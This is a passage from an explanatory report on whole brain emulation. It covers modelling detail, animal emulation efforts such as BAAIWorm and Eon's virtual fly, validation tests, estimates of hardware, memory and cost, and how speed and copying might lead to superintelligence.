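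Most large brain models avoid the problem by keeping their synapses fixed. Suppose an emulated woman with fixed synapses hears a new colleague's name. The model might sustain the resulting pattern of firing for a few seconds, much as a person does by repeating the name silently, but once the activity fades, nothing in the network has changed. She would remember her childhood, because the scan captured the synapses that store those memories, but she would not remember the colleague.

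If the update rules were present but slightly wrong, the fault would be harder to notice. The emulation might talk normally on the first day, then form memories badly or drift in mood and character over the following weeks. As a rough comparison, someone who has taken a benzodiazepine can hold a sensible conversation but remember little of it the next day.

### Choosing a level of detail

Modellers also have to decide how finely to describe each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. The coarsest three describe the brain as functional modules, connected regions or populations of neurons. Level 4 is a network of individual spiking neurons, which the integrate-and-fire model can simulate. Level 5 adds ion channels and the voltages in different parts of each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals inside it. Levels 7 to 9 cover proteins, their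 states and their locations. Level 10 follows the random behaviour of single molecules, and level 11 is quantum mechanics. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected the required level of detail to be between levels 4 and 6.

Levels 4 and 5 differ partly in how they represent a neuron's shape. An integrate-and-fire model treats the neuron as a single point, but a real neuron has long branches that can process signals before they reach the cell body. A compartment model divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage and channels. Some models use thousands of segments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations.

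Simulating every atom in a brain is unrealistic. Atom-level simulations usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at best, while an ion channel may take milliseconds to open. They are more useful for working out how a channel behaves, which modellers can then describe with a simpler equation.

The survey recommends experiments on worms, fish and flies to find out which level of detail is sufficient. Researchers would collect as much detail as possible about one animal, build models that include different amounts of it, and see which omissions make the models predict poorly.

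### Mandelbaum's objection

Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that the question of how much detail an emulation needs undermines much of the optimism about emulation. He thinks the promise of copying a mind without explaining it depends on a fairly coarse level of detail being enough, and that most supporters have the connectome in mind as that level.

The connectome omits things that affect the mind. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a circuit, and in *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol influence aggression. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the wiring.

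Mandelbaum concludes that one of two views must be right. On the first, which he calls subneural functionalism, a mental state is defined by what it does, but the parts that matter are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller. Builders would need far more data than a connectome holds, and if they needed every molecule, the project would be unfeasible. The second, the biological theory of consciousness, which he draws from the philosopher Ned Block, holds that conscious experience requires the brain's particular biological machinery, so an emulation on a computer would not be conscious.

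He also doubts that an emulation without consciousness would be much use. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation that felt nothing might want nothing. It might also lack beliefs, if a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. A billion such emulations would be, in his words, "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to direct. This challenges Shulman's claim that emulations could replace human workers whether or not they have mental states.

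Supporters can accept nearly all of Mandelbaum's evidence and still reject his conclusion. The serious proposals include more than the connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria for a minimal emulation also cover interacting neuromodulators, and expansion microscopy can already label some of the relevant proteins. A model could also be far more detailed than a wiring diagram without copying every molecule. For example, it could represent dopamine by its concentration in each small region and by the receptors on each type of cell. The effects of drugs fit this approach well, since the same wiring behaves differently when its chemical settings change, and a model can include those settings.

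The argument about motivation has a deeper problem, because Mandelbaum grants, for the sake of argument, that every mental event is a physical event. If so, an accurate emulation would reproduce the physical causes that make a person get up and work. If an emulation sat idle when the original person would have worked, it would not match that person's behaviour, and its builders could look for the error in, say, its model of the dopamine system. Whether the emulation felt any desire would remain an open question, but its usefulness would not depend on the answer.

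The objection does refute the view that a connectome is enough. It also weakens the claim that emulation needs little theory, because each chemical added to the model requires more measurements and more rules. How many more is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from small animals.

### The worm

*C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. In 1986, White and colleagues published its wiring, pieced together from several worms, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Forty years later, nobody has built a model that does everything the worm does.

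OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, joined a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body that could crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm can't respond to what it touches.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, links a simulated worm's nervous system, body and surroundings in a feedback loop. It models 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The team checked five of the neuron models against electrical recordings from real cells and set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant, and removing synapses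 or gap junctions impaired its forward movement.

The model is impressive engineering, but it falls well short of an emulation. It includes 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total. The team compared how strongly each pair of neurons fired together in the model and in the animal, and reported a mean squared error of 0.076, so the correlations, which range from −1 to 1, were typically off by about 0.28. The optimisation could assign synaptic properties that don't match the worm's real neurotransmitters, so the network may reproduce the worm's activity through the wrong mechanisms. The model also doesn't learn, whereas real worms learn to associate smells with food or danger.

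The worm has been hard to emulate partly because its neurons are hard to measure. Many of them signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, researchers have electrical recordings from only a few neurons, and the worm's body bends constantly under the microscope. Up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, which complicates models that combine data from many animals.

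Machine learning avoids some of these difficulties by predicting activity without modelling any biology, though such a model is a simulation and not an emulation. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict about 20 to 30 steps ahead, at around 0.7 seconds per step. If errors kept falling with more data as they had so far, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

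### The fruit fly's brain, and the 91% figure

Shiu and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* model of an adult fruit fly's brain is the best evidence that wiring alone can predict a good deal. It includes over 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter sets whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

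The team fitted only one number, the strength of each synapse, which is the same throughout the brain. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then stimulated other sensory neurons in the model and compared the results with real flies. For feeding, they activated neurons that respond to sugar, water and bitter tastes, along with a less understood group called Ir94e. For grooming, they activated neurons that detect movement of the antennae. The team imaged calcium in living brains to check predictions about which neurons would become active, and used genetic tools and light to check predictions about what would happen if a neuron were silenced or switched on. The model also made a new prediction that the Ir94e neurons inhibit feeding.

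Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model was 91% accurate across 164 experimental predictions in these tests, or about 149 correct. Shiu co-wrote their survey, so it does not independently confirm the result. Most of the tests concerned two circuits, feeding and grooming. The team had calibrated the model on the feeding circuit, so grooming is the more independent test. The 91% figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour or brain activity the model reproduces.

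The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. It also has no gap junctions or learning, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitatory signals. On the survey's scales for emulation, it does well on wiring and the share of neurons included, but poorly on plasticity, neuromodulation and neuron detail.

Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system with 64 types of cell and about 45,000 neurons, wired according to a template from partial connectomes. They trained the remaining parameters on film clips until the network could detect motion. The model then reproduced known properties of real cells, including which directions of movement they respond to most strongly. Because many of its values came from training, it does not describe any particular fly.

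### Eon's uploaded fly

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and eating, with an animation of brain activity shown alongside. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly," a claim that millions of people saw.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a combination of existing parts. Shiu, who was on the team, had supplied the main brain model. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a program converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands that move the body. Most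 of these output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body.

| Behaviour | What the connectome-based models supply | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in the neuron oDN1 sets the forward speed | A controller trained to imitate real flies moves the legs |
| Steering | Activity in DNa01 and DNa02 signals a turn | Hand-set rules convert the activity into a turn |
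| Grooming | Touch neurons in the antennae activate descending neurons for grooming | The body's controllers carry out the movement |
| Feeding | Taste neurons activate the motor neuron MN9 | The team chose how contact with food activates taste neurons and how MN9 drives feeding |
| Vision | The visual model's activity feeds into the main brain model | It has little effect on behaviour |
| Escape | Neurons that detect approaching objects activate escape neurons | The team had not yet connected these to the body |

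Signals from sugar or dust do pass through a model of the fly's real connectome before they reach the neurons that trigger feeding or grooming. But the team used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. They also did not simulate the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where thousands of neurons turn signals from the brain into coordinated steps.

Eon Systems was open about most of this. It called the visual activity "decorative" and acknowledged that the team had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand. It also said that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing, and warned against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can recover the animal's full range of behaviour. It gave no accuracy figure for the virtual fly. The 91% figure comes from Shiu's earlier tests, which involved no virtual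 body.

Critics objected to the word "uploaded" and to what the video seemed to show. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in controllers for walking and grooming can hide a brain model's mistakes. Those controllers could turn even random signals into movement that looks like a fly's. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also noted that Shiu's model triggered the behaviour on the left of the screen, while the glowing activity on the right came from a separate model, Lappalainen's.

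*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, suggests that a short script could produce much the same video by telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on contact with sugar and otherwise walk forward. The NeuroMechFly team had already published a video of similar behaviour produced without a connectome.

Andregg replied, in remarks to The Verge quoted in the essay, that uploading isn't binary and has "different levels". But the essay points out that, by that definition, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. Calling the model an upload also suggests that a particular animal now exists in the computer. Carboncopies Foundation calls a model generic if it doesn't carry an individual's memories or synaptic strengths. Eon's fly has one animal's wiring, but its synapses all share a single fitted strength, and nobody tested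 it for anything that animal had learned.

The two sides agree on almost all the technical facts, and the critics are right that those facts don't support the headline. The team could still find out how much the connectome contributes by controlling the same body with a script, with random signals and with a scrambled connectome, in situations where the right action isn't obvious. If the real wiring did clearly better, the demonstration would be evidence for the brain model and not only for the body.

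### Fish and mice

Young zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record activity across most of the brain while the animal responds to its surroundings. In 2024, Vishwanathan and colleagues reconstructed about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a region of one fish's brainstem that helps control the eyes. They built a simple model in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. This result supports the idea that wiring can predict function, although only for one small circuit with a well-understood job.

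Liu and colleagues' simZFish reproduces a reflex in which a fish swims to hold its position when its surroundings seem to drift. The team put the model in a robot, which held its place in moving water by sight alone. Because they fitted the model to recordings of neural activity and behaviour, it provides little evidence about whether a scan alone would be enough to build a working copy.

Work on mammals is much further behind. The Blue Brain Project built a model of part of the rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, but it had no connectome. Its software placed synapses where branches of model neurons came close together, then removed many of them to match measured densities. This produced a plausible piece of rat cortex, but not a copy of any particular rat's.

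A model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute shows why one kind of test isn't enough. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled about 52,000 neurons in detail, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and tuned the connections so that firing rates resembled recordings from living mice. Three years later, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model didn't match a different measurement, the pattern of electrical current across the layers of the cortex. They had to adjust the connections and add feedback from other areas to improve the fit.

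The most accurate predictions of mouse brain activity may come from models that are not built to copy the brain's parts. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons while mice watched films. The network could predict how the neurons would respond to new films, and after training it on eight mice, they could adapt it to others by retraining only its input and output stages. In the survey's terms, this network is a good simulation, so predicting activity accurately is not enough to show that a model is an emulation.

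### How to test an emulation

The field has no agreed standard for success. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using several different tests, because a model can pass any one of them for the wrong reasons.

The most direct test of a copy is to compare its neural activity with the original brain's. ZAPBench, a benchmark built on recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, measures how well a model can predict 30 seconds of activity from the previous 10. The score is the average error per neuron. The roadmap's standard is that errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, which researchers can measure by showing an animal the same stimulus many times and recording how much its responses vary. Carboncopies Foundation adds that the activity should also match when the animal is doing nothing in particular, which would rule out models that are silent at rest.

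Perturbing neurons is a better way to tell an emulation from an imitation. Researchers silence or activate a neuron in the animal, make the same change in the model and compare the results. A model with the correct causal structure should match the animal, as Shiu's model did for feeding and grooming. Training a network only on undisturbed recordings doesn't ensure that it will.

A copied brain needs a body, real or simulated, to produce behaviour. Zador and colleagues (2023) proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if its behaviour in new surroundings and tasks is indistinguishable from a real animal's. Given the dispute over Eon's fly, any such test should include a control in which a simple script runs the same body. It should also involve choices the body's controllers can't make by themselves.

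Learning experiments can test whether the model's update rules are right. A five-day-old zebrafish larva gradually stops startling at a repeated harmless stimulus. This effect has rapid, short-term and long-term forms, and the long-term form requires the fish to make new proteins. A faithful model should show all three forms, with the same delays and rate of recovery, but a model with fixed synapses would not show the long-term form.

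Animals could also provide a first test of whether an emulation preserves an individual. Genetically identical flies differ in small habits, such as a preference for turning left or right that lasts for days. Researchers could measure this preference in many flies, scan their brains, build a model from each scan and ask someone who had not seen the measurements to match each model to its fly. If the models captured only what the flies have in common, the matches would be no better than chance.

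For a person, the equivalent test would cover memories and character. Because scanning destroys the brain, nobody could compare the emulation with its living original, so testing would have to begin before the scan. The volunteer could answer questions about events that only they and a friend remember and neither has written down, so that a model trained on diaries could only guess. The volunteer could also repeat the same tests of personality, judgement and skill over several months to show how much their answers vary naturally.

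The emulation would then take the same tests on the same schedule. Its early answers would mostly show whether the scan had captured old memories and whether the model could retrieve them. Later sessions would show whether it remembered the earlier ones, learned new skills at the volunteer's usual pace and kept a recognisable temperament. Some change would be natural in anyone who had woken up inside a computer, so drift alone would not prove the model faulty. Builders could separate the causes by running several copies of one scan in the same surroundings, some with more biological detail than others. If the detailed copies stayed alike while the simpler ones drifted from them, the simpler models would be missing biological detail that matters.

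## Running an emulated brain: computing power, speed and cost

Testing an emulated human would require a computer that can repeatedly update every neuron and synapse in the model at close to the speed of a living brain. The computing power needed depends on how detailed the model is, so Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 arithmetic operations per second.

Such a computer could run short of processing power, memory or communication capacity between chips. It has to store the state of every synapse where its chips can fetch it in time, and the chips have to exchange signals because a neuron on one chip may connect to thousands of neurons on others.

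### Arithmetic

Zanichelli and colleagues use two reference scenarios. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley ion channels, and its synapses have the short-term plasticity of the Tsodyks-Markram model. Both scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

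The detailed scenario covers 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, with 10,000 time steps for each second of brain time. A synapse needs about 8 operations per step, or 80,000 a second, and a neuron needs about 3.45 million a second:

Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10^19

Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10^17

Total: about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so the emulation would need about 200,000 of them. Its headline speed is some 15 times higher but applies only to multiplying dense blocks of numbers, which is most of what a language model does. A brain's wiring is too sparse and irregular for an emulation to reach that speed. Zanichelli and colleagues judged a human emulation to be within reach of xAI's Colossus, a cluster that then had 100,000 H100s, but they used the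 headline speed. At 67 trillion operations a second per chip, Colossus had about half the computing power required.

Fetching the data would be even harder. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads every synapse's data at every step, it has to read 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so this would take about 9 million chips.

Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. If a neuron fires about once a second, its synapses have nothing to transmit in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. Between spikes, a synapse's state decays along a known curve, so a program can ignore it until the next spike arrives and then calculate its current state directly. That takes about 100 operations per spike instead of 80,000 every second, which reduces the arithmetic for synapses 800-fold. But the computer still has to update the neurons' voltages at every step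 because they change continuously, so the total falls only about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 4,700 chips.

The real saving would probably be smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that tracking a vast number of separate events can cancel much of the gain, especially when many neurons fire at once. If the total fell only tenfold, the arithmetic would still need about 20,000 chips.

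### Memory

Skipping idle synapses doesn't free any memory, because the computer has to store a synapse whether or not it is active. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. An emulation that learns also has to store such things as each synapse's recent activity and calcium level, which could double the total to about 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory:

3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips

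5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

The size of the machine would therefore depend on memory rather than arithmetic. Estimates based on existing software are similar. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues stored 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte chip. At that density, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would fill about 67,000 chips. They also expect their method to fit 100 trillion synapses on the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has 23,536 chips according to *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025). At that higher density, a human brain would need about 40,000 chips.

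Getting down to 10,000 or 20,000 H100s would require compression. Builders could store many of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which might reduce 5 petabytes to 3.5, or about 44,000 chips. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, where they found that a small cortical circuit still behaved accurately with 16-bit synaptic strengths. But the synapses in that circuit didn't learn, and rounding could erase the small changes that learning depends on.

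To fit the rest into 20,000 chips, builders would also have to delete more than half the synapses, or more than three-quarters to fit it into 10,000. They would start with the weakest, since synapses vary greatly in strength and many have little effect. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning. Pruning is also questionable in a copy of a person, because some of the weak synapses might have strengthened later. The 20,000-chip figure is therefore optimistic, and 40,000 to 60,000 is a safer estimate for an emulation that keeps all its synapses.

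Better chips will help, but memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold over the same interval. The American supercomputer El Capitan does about 42,400 times as much arithmetic as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory would just about hold one human emulation.

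### Speed

In the detailed scenario, the emulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds. To run at human speed, the computer has to finish all the calculation and communication for each step within that time, and to run N times faster, within 100/N microseconds.

If the emulation runs on 20,000 H100s, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron needs 345 operations per step, so each chip has to do about 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 can do about 130 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it needs about 11 microseconds to update its neurons.

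| Speed relative to a human | Time available per step | Time left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | None |

This machine could therefore run an emulation at no more than roughly five times human speed, fast enough to do a 40-hour working week in eight hours. Reaching that speed requires 16-bit arithmetic, because with 32-bit numbers, updating the neurons alone would take about 22 microseconds, too long for a fivefold speed-up.

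Adding chips would leave each with fewer neurons to update, but the chips would have more signals to exchange. Schöfmann and colleagues ran into this problem with a model of a square millimetre of cortex, which has 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. It ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four processors, a record for that circuit, but only 15.6 times faster on eight. Every message also takes a minimum time to arrive. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hop across the network of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, takes 1.07 microseconds. At 100 times human speed, a single hop would take longer than a whole time step of the simulation.

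The communication limit is less strict than this suggests, because signals in a brain also take time to travel. If a spike needs two milliseconds to reach a neuron on another chip, the sending chip has 20 steps to deliver it. The shortest delay between chips determines how often they must synchronise. Feng and colleagues use the longer delays to send spikes in the background while the processors keep calculating. Builders could also keep closely connected neurons on the same chip, so that most of the urgent signals never cross the network.

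The fivefold figure is therefore an estimate for one design on current hardware, and special-purpose machines might do better. The processors in Schöfmann and colleagues' experiment are fast because each core has its own memory beside it, but that memory is small, so emulating a whole brain would take many processors. At four processors for 300 million synapses, a human brain would need about 2.3 million, and the network between them would slow the emulation down.

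### The largest simulations so far

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time comes from the slowest result, which used a firing rate well above the one assumed in the estimates here.

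But the model is far simpler than the survey's detailed scenario. It uses integrate-and-fire neurons and one-millisecond time steps, with no signal delays between neurons and no learning. The team derived the large-scale connections from MRI scans of one of the paper's authors, but MRI can't show individual neurons, so the detailed wiring is random. The machine had less than five bytes of memory for each synapse, and Golosio and colleagues note that the software does not store synapses individually.

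Feng and colleagues' CerebroSim, published in September 2026, also has 86 billion simple neurons but raises the number of synapses to 100 trillion. It ran on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, with a total of 11.2 million processor cores. Feng and colleagues report how efficiently the work spread across the machine, but not how fast the simulation ran compared with real time.

CerebroSim saves memory by not storing its synapses. When a neuron fires, a random-number generator recreates that neuron's connections from a fixed starting number, so they are the same every time. In a test on part of the model, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. This method works only because the connections are random and never change. An emulated person's wiring would have to come from a scan, and it would change whenever the person learned something, so the computer would have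 to store it.

LineShine is more encouraging than the trick because the nodes in that run have a total of 9.4 petabytes of ordinary memory. That is enough to hold the full state of a human brain's synapses, though it is slower than the fast memory on an H100.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, human-scale network | 65 billion | 16 trillion | IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer | 388 times slower than real time |
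| Lu and colleagues, human-scale network | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Feng and colleagues, human-scale network | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |
| Golosio and colleagues, part of macaque cortex | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 graphics chips | About 15 times slower |
| Schöfmann and colleagues, cortical circuit | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 processors | 22.7 times faster |

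The Compass figures come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). All five runs used simple neurons with no internal structure. Simulating detailed neurons takes much more computing power. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex with 9 million detailed neurons, which ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A human brain has more than 9,000 times as many neurons.

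These runs show that a computer can hold a network with as many neurons as a human brain. None combined that size with real-time speed, detailed neurons, one person's wiring and synapses that change with learning.

### The price of an hour

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so renting 20,000 of them costs about $40,000 an hour. An hour of thought would therefore cost $40,000 if the emulation ran at human speed, or $8,000 if it ran at five times human speed. A senior professional might charge $200 an hour, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive. Running it without a break for a year would cost about $350 million. If builders kept every synapse and needed 62,500 chips, the rental cost would rise to $125,000 an hour.

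For comparison, the same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large language model if each copy occupies 8 to 16 chips.

Electricity would be a small part of the cost of running an emulation, so builders would have to use far fewer chips to make emulations cheap. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each signal that crosses a synapse. If each of 170 trillion synapses carried one signal a second using that much energy, the emulation would use about 2.2 megawatts before networking and cooling, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that power would cost about $220 an hour.

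### Simplifying or distilling the emulation

In 2020, the researcher Joe Carlsmith gave a central estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the brain's cognitive work. That is about 14,000 times less than the survey's detailed scenario and about 320 times less than the version that skips idle synapses. Fifteen H100s could supply 10^15 operations a second for $30 an hour.

Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, given suitable software, whereas the survey estimated the computing power needed to reproduce the activity of the brain's parts. Even if Carlsmith's figure is right, it does not show that anyone could turn an emulation into software that efficient.

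Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory in total, less than a tenth of a bit for each synapse in a human brain. At just one byte per synapse, an emulation would need more than 2,000 chips and cost over $4,000 an hour. To run on fifteen chips, the software would therefore have to stop representing individual synapses, because simpler equations for neurons and synapses would not be enough.

For that to work, most of the brain's detail would have to be unimportant for thinking. Some of it probably is. Evolution was limited to slow, unreliable parts, and much of the brain's activity controls the body. Some patients lose much of their brain tissue and can still think and speak. But an emulation of a particular person also has to preserve that person's memories and judgement, and nobody knows how much detail those require.

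Distillation is another way to shrink an emulation. Builders would run the full emulation, record what it does, and train a smaller neural network to imitate it. In the survey's terms, the smaller network would be a simulation. Whether it would be the same kind of mind as the original is a separate question. To run at human speed for the same hourly cost as a professional who charges $200 an hour, the network would have to fit on 100 chips.

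If the brain divides neatly into regions, builders could record every spike that enters and leaves a region, then train a small network to replace that region. The network's success would depend on the data it learned from. Collecting that data would be much easier in an emulation than in a living brain, because the computer could record every neuron without error. Wang and colleagues' network for predicting mouse brain activity is a small step in this direction.

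If the regions were too interconnected to replace one by one, the smaller network would have to learn from what the emulation said and did. Like the language model trained on a diary, it would have too little information.

Slow changes would be the hardest to learn. To imitate how someone's beliefs and character develop over a year, the network would need year-long examples. At five times human speed, a year of emulated life would take 73 days to produce and cost about $70 million. A hundred years of varied experience would cost about $7 billion, and copies of the person would have to live through all of it. Distillation might therefore produce a cheap network that holds a convincing conversation long before it produces one that matures as the original person would.

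## Expanding an emulated human's cognition to superintelligence

Even a cheap and perfectly accurate emulation would be no more intelligent than the person it copied. To reach superintelligence, its makers could run it faster, run many copies of it, alter it, or have it do research that leads to something more intelligent.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why copying a brain more accurately isn't enough to reach superintelligence. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Human reproduction isn't, because improving the process of conception doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation isn't either, because past a certain point, a finer scan or a more detailed model makes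 the emulation more faithful to the original but not more intelligent.

### Speed

An emulation running at five times human speed has five minutes to think for every minute that passes. This would help a great deal in a negotiation or an emergency, and over a year it adds up to four extra years of work. Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that even a 10% difference in speed gives the faster mind more than an extra month each year. But doing five years' work in a year doesn't by itself make an emulation superintelligent, since a small team of ordinary humans can do the same.

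A machine built from 20,000 of today's chips could reach only about five times human speed, but writers on speed superintelligence consider much higher speeds. Hanson (2016), an economist, takes a thousand times human speed as typical in *The Age of Em*, which uses standard social science to predict what a society of cheap emulated workers, or "ems", would be like.

An emulated mathematician running at a thousand times human speed could do ten years of work on a problem in less than four days. Software design and legal research would speed up almost as much, because they consist mostly of thinking, reading and writing. Physical processes would not speed up, so a cell culture that needs a week to grow would take 19 years of the emulation's time, and a one-year drug trial would take a thousand years. Operators could slow or pause the emulation during the wait, but the laboratory would still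 limit how many rounds of experiments an emulated scientist could complete in a year.

Distance also matters more at this speed. Hanson calculates that ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable lag. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to cover that distance and return, which feels like a tenth of a second to them. A signal from London to New York and back would take at least 37 of their seconds, and if a human colleague paused for one second, they would wait 17 minutes. Fast emulations would therefore deal mainly with each other, and a person who ran alone at high speed might be very isolated.

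Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible as they adapt to experience, so an em could no longer compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. This is a guess, since nobody has lived that long. If he is right, an em running at a thousand times human speed would become uncompetitive within months. At a million times human speed, which Bostrom imagined would allow a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, it would reach the age of 300 in under three hours. Sustaining good work for the full thousand years would then require a series of fresh copies, each learning from the previous one's records.

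### Copying and Hanson's em economy

A human surgeon or engineer takes decades to raise and train, and the next one takes just as long. An employer could instead train one emulation and copy it. Hanson expects employers to train many copies of an emulation in different ways, pick the one that turns out best, and copy it for as many jobs as they can fill.

He calls all the copies of one original human a clan. Competition between clans would be fierce, because copies of the best worker in a trade could fill every job in it. By the time employers could choose among about 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful small changes to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Most of the money would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Short-lived copies called "spurs" would do most of the work, each starting at the beginning of a working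 day and ending or retiring by its close.

Hanson estimates that such an economy would double in size every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce other equipment, whereas today's economy has to wait for people to grow up. He doesn't think the speed of the ems would contribute much. He bases the estimate on how long factories take to make their own mass in goods and on the historical trend in growth rates, so it is a bold extrapolation.

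The scenario also depends on cheap emulations, competitive markets and light regulation. Running an emulation at five times human speed on today's chips would cost $8,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive for an em economy to begin.

If copying an emulated human produces superintelligence, it is the collective kind, so copying helps little with work that is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only slightly sooner than one person would.

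### A thousand copies of one researcher

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of a battery chemist at five times human speed. If each copy spends as much of its subjective time at work as she did, together they do 5,000 researcher-years of work every calendar year. At current rental prices, running them would cost about $350 billion a year, or $70 million per researcher-year.

Now give them a programme that would take her 100 years alone. Assume that 90 of those years are thinking that the copies can share out, five are thinking in which each step depends on the one before, and five are spent waiting for battery tests. The time needed, in years, is:

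T = 90 ÷ (5 × 1,000) + 5 ÷ 5 + 5 ≈ 6.02

The copies finish the shared thinking in less than a week. The sequential thinking takes a year, and the tests still take five years. The programme finishes about 17 times sooner than it would have with her alone, even though the laboratory has 5,000 times as much labour. If the laboratory could run enough tests side by side to cut the waiting to one year, the programme would finish about 50 times sooner.

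This is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Sotala applies to digital minds. The part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra workers can speed it up. He also cites computer scientist John Gustafson's more hopeful observation that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. The laboratory could study hundreds of battery designs at once instead of finishing one design sooner.

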